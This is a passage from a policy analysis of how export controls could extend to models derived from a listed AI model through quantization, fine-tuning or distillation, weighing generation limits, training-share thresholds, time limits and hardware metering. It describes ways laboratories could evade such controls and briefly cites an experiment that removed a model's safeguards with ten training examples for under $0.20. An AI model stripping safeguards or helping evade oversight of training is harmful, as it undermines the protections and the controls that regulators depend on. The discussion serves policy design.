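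A licence requirement for selling P privately to a foreign company would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the developer is not trying to tell the public anything and foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. A rule against posting Pf would be much harder to defend if P's weights were already public, because the government would have to show that the small change from P to Pf was itself dangerous.

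Sanctions on a model's answers raise a related problem. Some researchers want to use emergency powers against distillation, but the Berman Amendment bars the president from using those powers to regulate "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on the amendment in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs are also informational materials, as Harvard Law Review notes. The Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only works that already exist at the time of the transaction. A model's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it, so an order against selling P's answers to a named laboratory might well stand. The published weights of S already exist, so an order forbidding Americans to download them would be more open to challenge under the amendment.

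## Where the chain of inheritance could stop

Existing law would rarely cover S, so a government that wanted to control it would probably need a new rule. If that rule covered S because S had learned from P, officials would struggle to explain why it should not also cover G, which learned from S, or the next model trained on G. Without a limit, the control would spread to most new models, including many whose makers had never used P.

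### How quickly descendants accumulate

Open-weight models show how many derivatives a model can have when anyone may build on it. Most are outside the EAR because their weights are public, so their numbers indicate the workload BIS could face under a rule with no limit on inheritance, not its current workload. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, one family gains about 70,000 derivatives a year, compared with the roughly 40,000 licence applications a year that BIS handled in the early 2020s for goods and technology of every kind.

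Most of these derivatives are small changes. In Hugging Face's undated table *hf derivatives monthly*, 70 percent of the Qwen derivatives are adapters, 21 percent are fine-tuned models and 7 percent are quantized copies. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced one IBM model's family through 147 models and five generations. But only 7 percent of downloads go to models two or more steps from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

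Officials could ignore models that hardly anyone uses, but many models would remain, and popularity is a poor guide to risk because a hostile recipient needs to download a model only once. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that 1.5 percent of public repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads. That 1.5 percent is about 44,000 of 2.96 million repositories.

Training text is harder to trace than weights. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Developers filter what they collect, so the share in their training data may be quite different. Suppose AI wrote a quarter of a new model's training text, and P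 wrote 16 percent of that quarter. P's share would be 4 percent, the same as in T, even though the new model's developers had only copied public web pages.

### What the rules decide for the five models

The table shows which of the five models each approach would cover if the United States had listed P and the country where the derived models were made had signed the nuclear-style undertaking.

| Rule | Pq | Pf | S | T | G |
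|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear clause, if the supplier must show descent | Yes | Yes | If learning from outputs counts | As for S | Only through S |
| Nuclear clause, with the same-type presumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct product and incorporated content | Yes | Probably, depending on price | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| January 2025 compute count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
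| Fresh test of each model | If capable enough | If capable enough | If capable enough | If capable enough | If capable enough |
| Action against extraction | No | No | Penalties for its makers | Penalties, unless the scale is too small | No |

The three approaches based on ancestry give roughly the same results for Pq and Pf, but different results for models that learned from text. The compute count gives the strangest result, because it covers G but not T, even though T's makers bought answers directly from P.

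The widest possible rule would cover any model made from P's weights or trained on P's output, however many steps removed. It would cover all five models and the one trained on web pages. A government could narrow it with six kinds of limit. The table shows one version of each limit, applied alone.

| Limit | Which models it frees | What a company would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| One generation | G | Each model's parents, and whether it took weights or text from them |
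| More than ten percent of training | T | The amount of text from each source at every stage of training |
| Two years from P's release | None at first, then all five | When it received P's weights or answers, and when it transferred the new model |
| No control through published material | None, as the models stand | Dated copies of public sources |
| Restricted destinations and users only | All five, when they go anywhere else | Who received the model, who owns the recipient, and where the servers are |
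| Only if the maker knew or should have known | G, if its makers had no reason to suspect | What it asked its data suppliers, and their answers |

### Counting generations

A rule that limits inheritance to one generation has to define a generation. If every new file counted as one, a company could round P's weights and fine-tune the rounded copy within days. The result would be P's grandchild and therefore exempt from the controls, even though it kept nearly all of P's abilities. In the January 2025 rule, BIS treated different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model as a single teacher. A generation limit could similarly treat all models that contain P's weights as P, and count a new generation only when a new model trains on text generated by another model.

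A laboratory could still train a student of P that it never meant to sell, use it to generate text, and train its product on that text. The product would then be two steps from P, as G is. The extra step would cost money, but the intermediate model's text might work nearly as well for training as P's. Officials could count all the models made by one company as a single generation, but the laboratory could then pay an independent firm to make the intermediate model.

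Documentation also gets worse along the chain. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's documentation was, on average, about twice as long as its child's. For about 30 percent of the derived models, the documentation contained phrases that mark it as automatically generated.

### Ten percent at every step

Setting a minimum share of training would exempt T and the model trained on web pages. Many companies would also not have to investigate their suppliers, because a company that took less than ten percent of its training from other models' unpublished text would know it was exempt.

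The share measures how much text P supplied, which may differ greatly from how much P helped. If P only grades answers that the student wrote, nearly all the training text is the student's own. BIS's note counted data that another model "generated", and a laboratory could argue that a grade is not training data. The case is realistic, since Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude partly to grade another model's answers. A share limit would need a separate rule for teacher models that grade, and laboratories would have to log grades as well as text.

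The rule must also say how shares combine over several generations. Suppose four laboratories each train a model with $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The first takes ten percent of its training from P's unpublished answers, and each of the others takes ten percent from the model before it. If officials multiply the shares, P's share after $n$ steps is

$$0.1^n$$

Testing each link separately shows only whether each model derives enough from its immediate teacher. In the table, enough means ten percent or more.

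| Model in the chain | P's share when multiplied | Covered if shares are multiplied? | Covered link by link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 1% | No | Yes |
| Third | 0.1% | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.01% | No | Yes |

Multiplying the shares along the chain would end the control after one model, while testing each link separately would extend it indefinitely. BIS tested each link, but its threshold was "more than ten percent", so a chain at exactly ten percent would have escaped control. If each laboratory had used slightly more, all four models would have been on the list. On the earlier assumptions about model sizes, the total would have risen from about $3.07 \times 10^{26}$ operations for the first model to about $3.22 \times 10^{26}$ for the fourth. The total rises because each model adds its own training to everything it inherits, even though P's multiplied share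 falls to one part in ten thousand.

Multiplying makes more sense for general ability, but it could badly understate P's contribution to a narrow skill. If P was unusually good at finding software flaws, each laboratory might choose its ten percent from its teacher's best outputs on that subject. Much of the fourth model's skill at finding flaws could then come from P. The one-generation experiments described earlier cannot show how often that would happen.

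A model may also descend from P by more than one route, in which case officials would have to add the routes together. If a laboratory took ten percent of its training from S and ten percent from G, P's share would be

$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.16 = 0.056$$

or 5.6 percent. The laboratory could calculate that only if the makers of S and G told it what they had used. A test of each link needs less precise figures, but the laboratory would still have to know whether each earlier model had passed ten percent.

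### Setting an end date

A time limit avoids questions about how much P influenced a descendant. The nuclear clause's minimum of twenty years would be far too long, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Two years might be enough. The period should run from P's release date, which anyone can check. If it restarted with each new descendant, as the nuclear period could, a family of models that kept growing would never be free of controls.

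A laboratory could comply fully and still buy P's answers during the two years, store them, and begin training on them the day after the period ended. That may not matter if published models have overtaken P by then, because the laboratory could have learned as much from them. It would matter if P's answers still contained dangerous information that no published model could provide, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. For such cases, the government could let officials renew the control on one named ability, provided they first checked that no published model had it.

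### Exempting what is already public

Any rule that covers training on a model's outputs needs an exemption for public text. Otherwise, as machines write more of the web, almost every new language model would eventually fall under export controls. But as with the January 2025 rule, a company could post P's answers online just to qualify for the exemption.

A waiting period would help. The law could exempt text only if it had been openly available for six months before training and the laboratory had not arranged its publication. A developer that keeps dated copies of the pages it collects could fairly easily prove that the text met the six-month requirement, but officials would usually need a witness or internal messages to prove that the laboratory had arranged its publication.

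If S's makers publish its weights, exempting everything built on S would remove G and thousands of other models from control at once. But refusing the exemption would be worse for honest developers. If someone showed that a future Qwen model had learned from P, tens of thousands of people who had fine-tuned that model could be holding controlled files, and their number would grow by about 200 a day.

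### Looking at the recipient

Governments could keep a long chain of inheritance but apply it only to dangerous recipients. A French hospital could then receive any of the five models without a licence, while a Chinese military laboratory could receive none of them. The January 2025 rule partly worked this way, because its main exception depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company were headquartered. A Chinese firm could not qualify by opening an office in Paris.

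The limit fails if a French buyer meets every condition and then passes on a copy of the weights. BIS cited this risk as a reason for its presumption of denial. A record of the first recipient does not help much once someone else has the weights.

A more basic difficulty is that if S's makers are in China, S is already in the country the rule was meant to keep it out of, and they can use it there without exporting anything. Destination limits therefore work much better for Pq and Pf made by an allied company under a licence than for students trained by the laboratories that most worry American officials.

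### What the maker knew

A knowledge requirement would protect G's makers if they had bought text from S in good faith. The existing definition in the American EAR could work here. It counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions. The January 2025 rule added one that required American cloud companies to ask whether a customer meant to export the weights if they trained a listed model for it and its parent was outside the allied group.

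BIS could write a similar warning for buyers of training data. Buyers ought to be suspicious if a seller offers a trillion tokens of expert reasoning at a very low price and will not explain where they came from. Missing documentation alone could not be the test, because most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

Even the available documents may mislead. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence had changed in about 15 percent of them, usually from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, yet its most common replacements were standard licences with no such condition. A company could therefore rely in good faith on a permissive label that the previous developer had no right to attach.

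A dishonest company could deliberately keep itself ignorant by buying through a broker that signs a false statement. The company would have that statement on file, and officials would have to prove that it should have known the statement was false. They would also have to decide what happens if G's makers learn the truth later, for instance from a newspaper. The fairest rule would probably control new transfers from that day on, but not earlier ones.

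### If a group of states adopted the rule

Some of these difficulties would be smaller if several governments shared a rule. A developer could not avoid it by moving from California to Canada, and G's makers in France could ask their own government to obtain records from S's makers in Japan. Allies would also have less reason to complain that American law still applied to a product in their territory, since each would be applying its own law.

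The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows what such cooperation involves. The 2016 edition of its guidelines lists 48 governments, including China and Russia. They keep a common list and ask recipients for the promises described earlier. If one supplier thinks a recipient has broken those promises, the suppliers consult, and in the meantime none of them should undercut measures that another might take. Suppliers should also urge recipients to control exports of items made with the supplied technology, so that the next government in the chain takes over controlling them.

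A group for AI would need to agree on how to count inherited shares as well as on a list of models. If the United States tested each link and Japan multiplied the shares, the second model in the ten percent chain would be controlled in the United States but not in Japan, and its maker could ship it from Japan. Companies would also have more ancestors to check. A laboratory that now worried only about P might have to ask whether it had used listed models from Britain, France or South Korea, and whether to add together small shares from each.

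The most important missing member would probably be China, whose laboratories train some of the best open-weight models. If a Chinese laboratory trained and published S, the group would have to either let its own companies build on S or ban them from using a file that everyone else could download. A ban would mostly hurt members. Bringing China into the group would solve this, but only if Beijing and Washington could agree on evidence of descent that both could check.

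### Moving the control to the chips

In one published proposal, Gomes argues for a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's. His remedies for extraction and distillation include provenance registries, which would record where models came from. Such a registry would help honest laboratories answer questions about their suppliers, but as with any declaration, a laboratory could leave something out.

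Gomes wants to control mainly computing hardware rather than the circulation of models. Chips could keep a signed log of training runs and limit the work they do for anyone who refuses to be logged. Inspectors would then need to know how much training took place and where, but not which models were derived from which. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes other international proposals with a similar approach, including Belfield's plan for a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a plan by Ramiah and colleagues for chips that enforce a cap on operations.

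Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including meters on chips, were the least developed. He cites estimates that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Work begun now would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034, and by then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated and harder to supervise. Cloud companies' billing records are already available. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to hide the training.

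Hardware controls would also miss the smallest changes. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. A meter designed to find large training runs would not detect such a small run, or the few hours of work that produce Pq. Descent rules are strongest for these models. Meters would be better at detecting the longer training runs behind S, T and G, but they could not distinguish any of these three models from an unrelated model of the same size.
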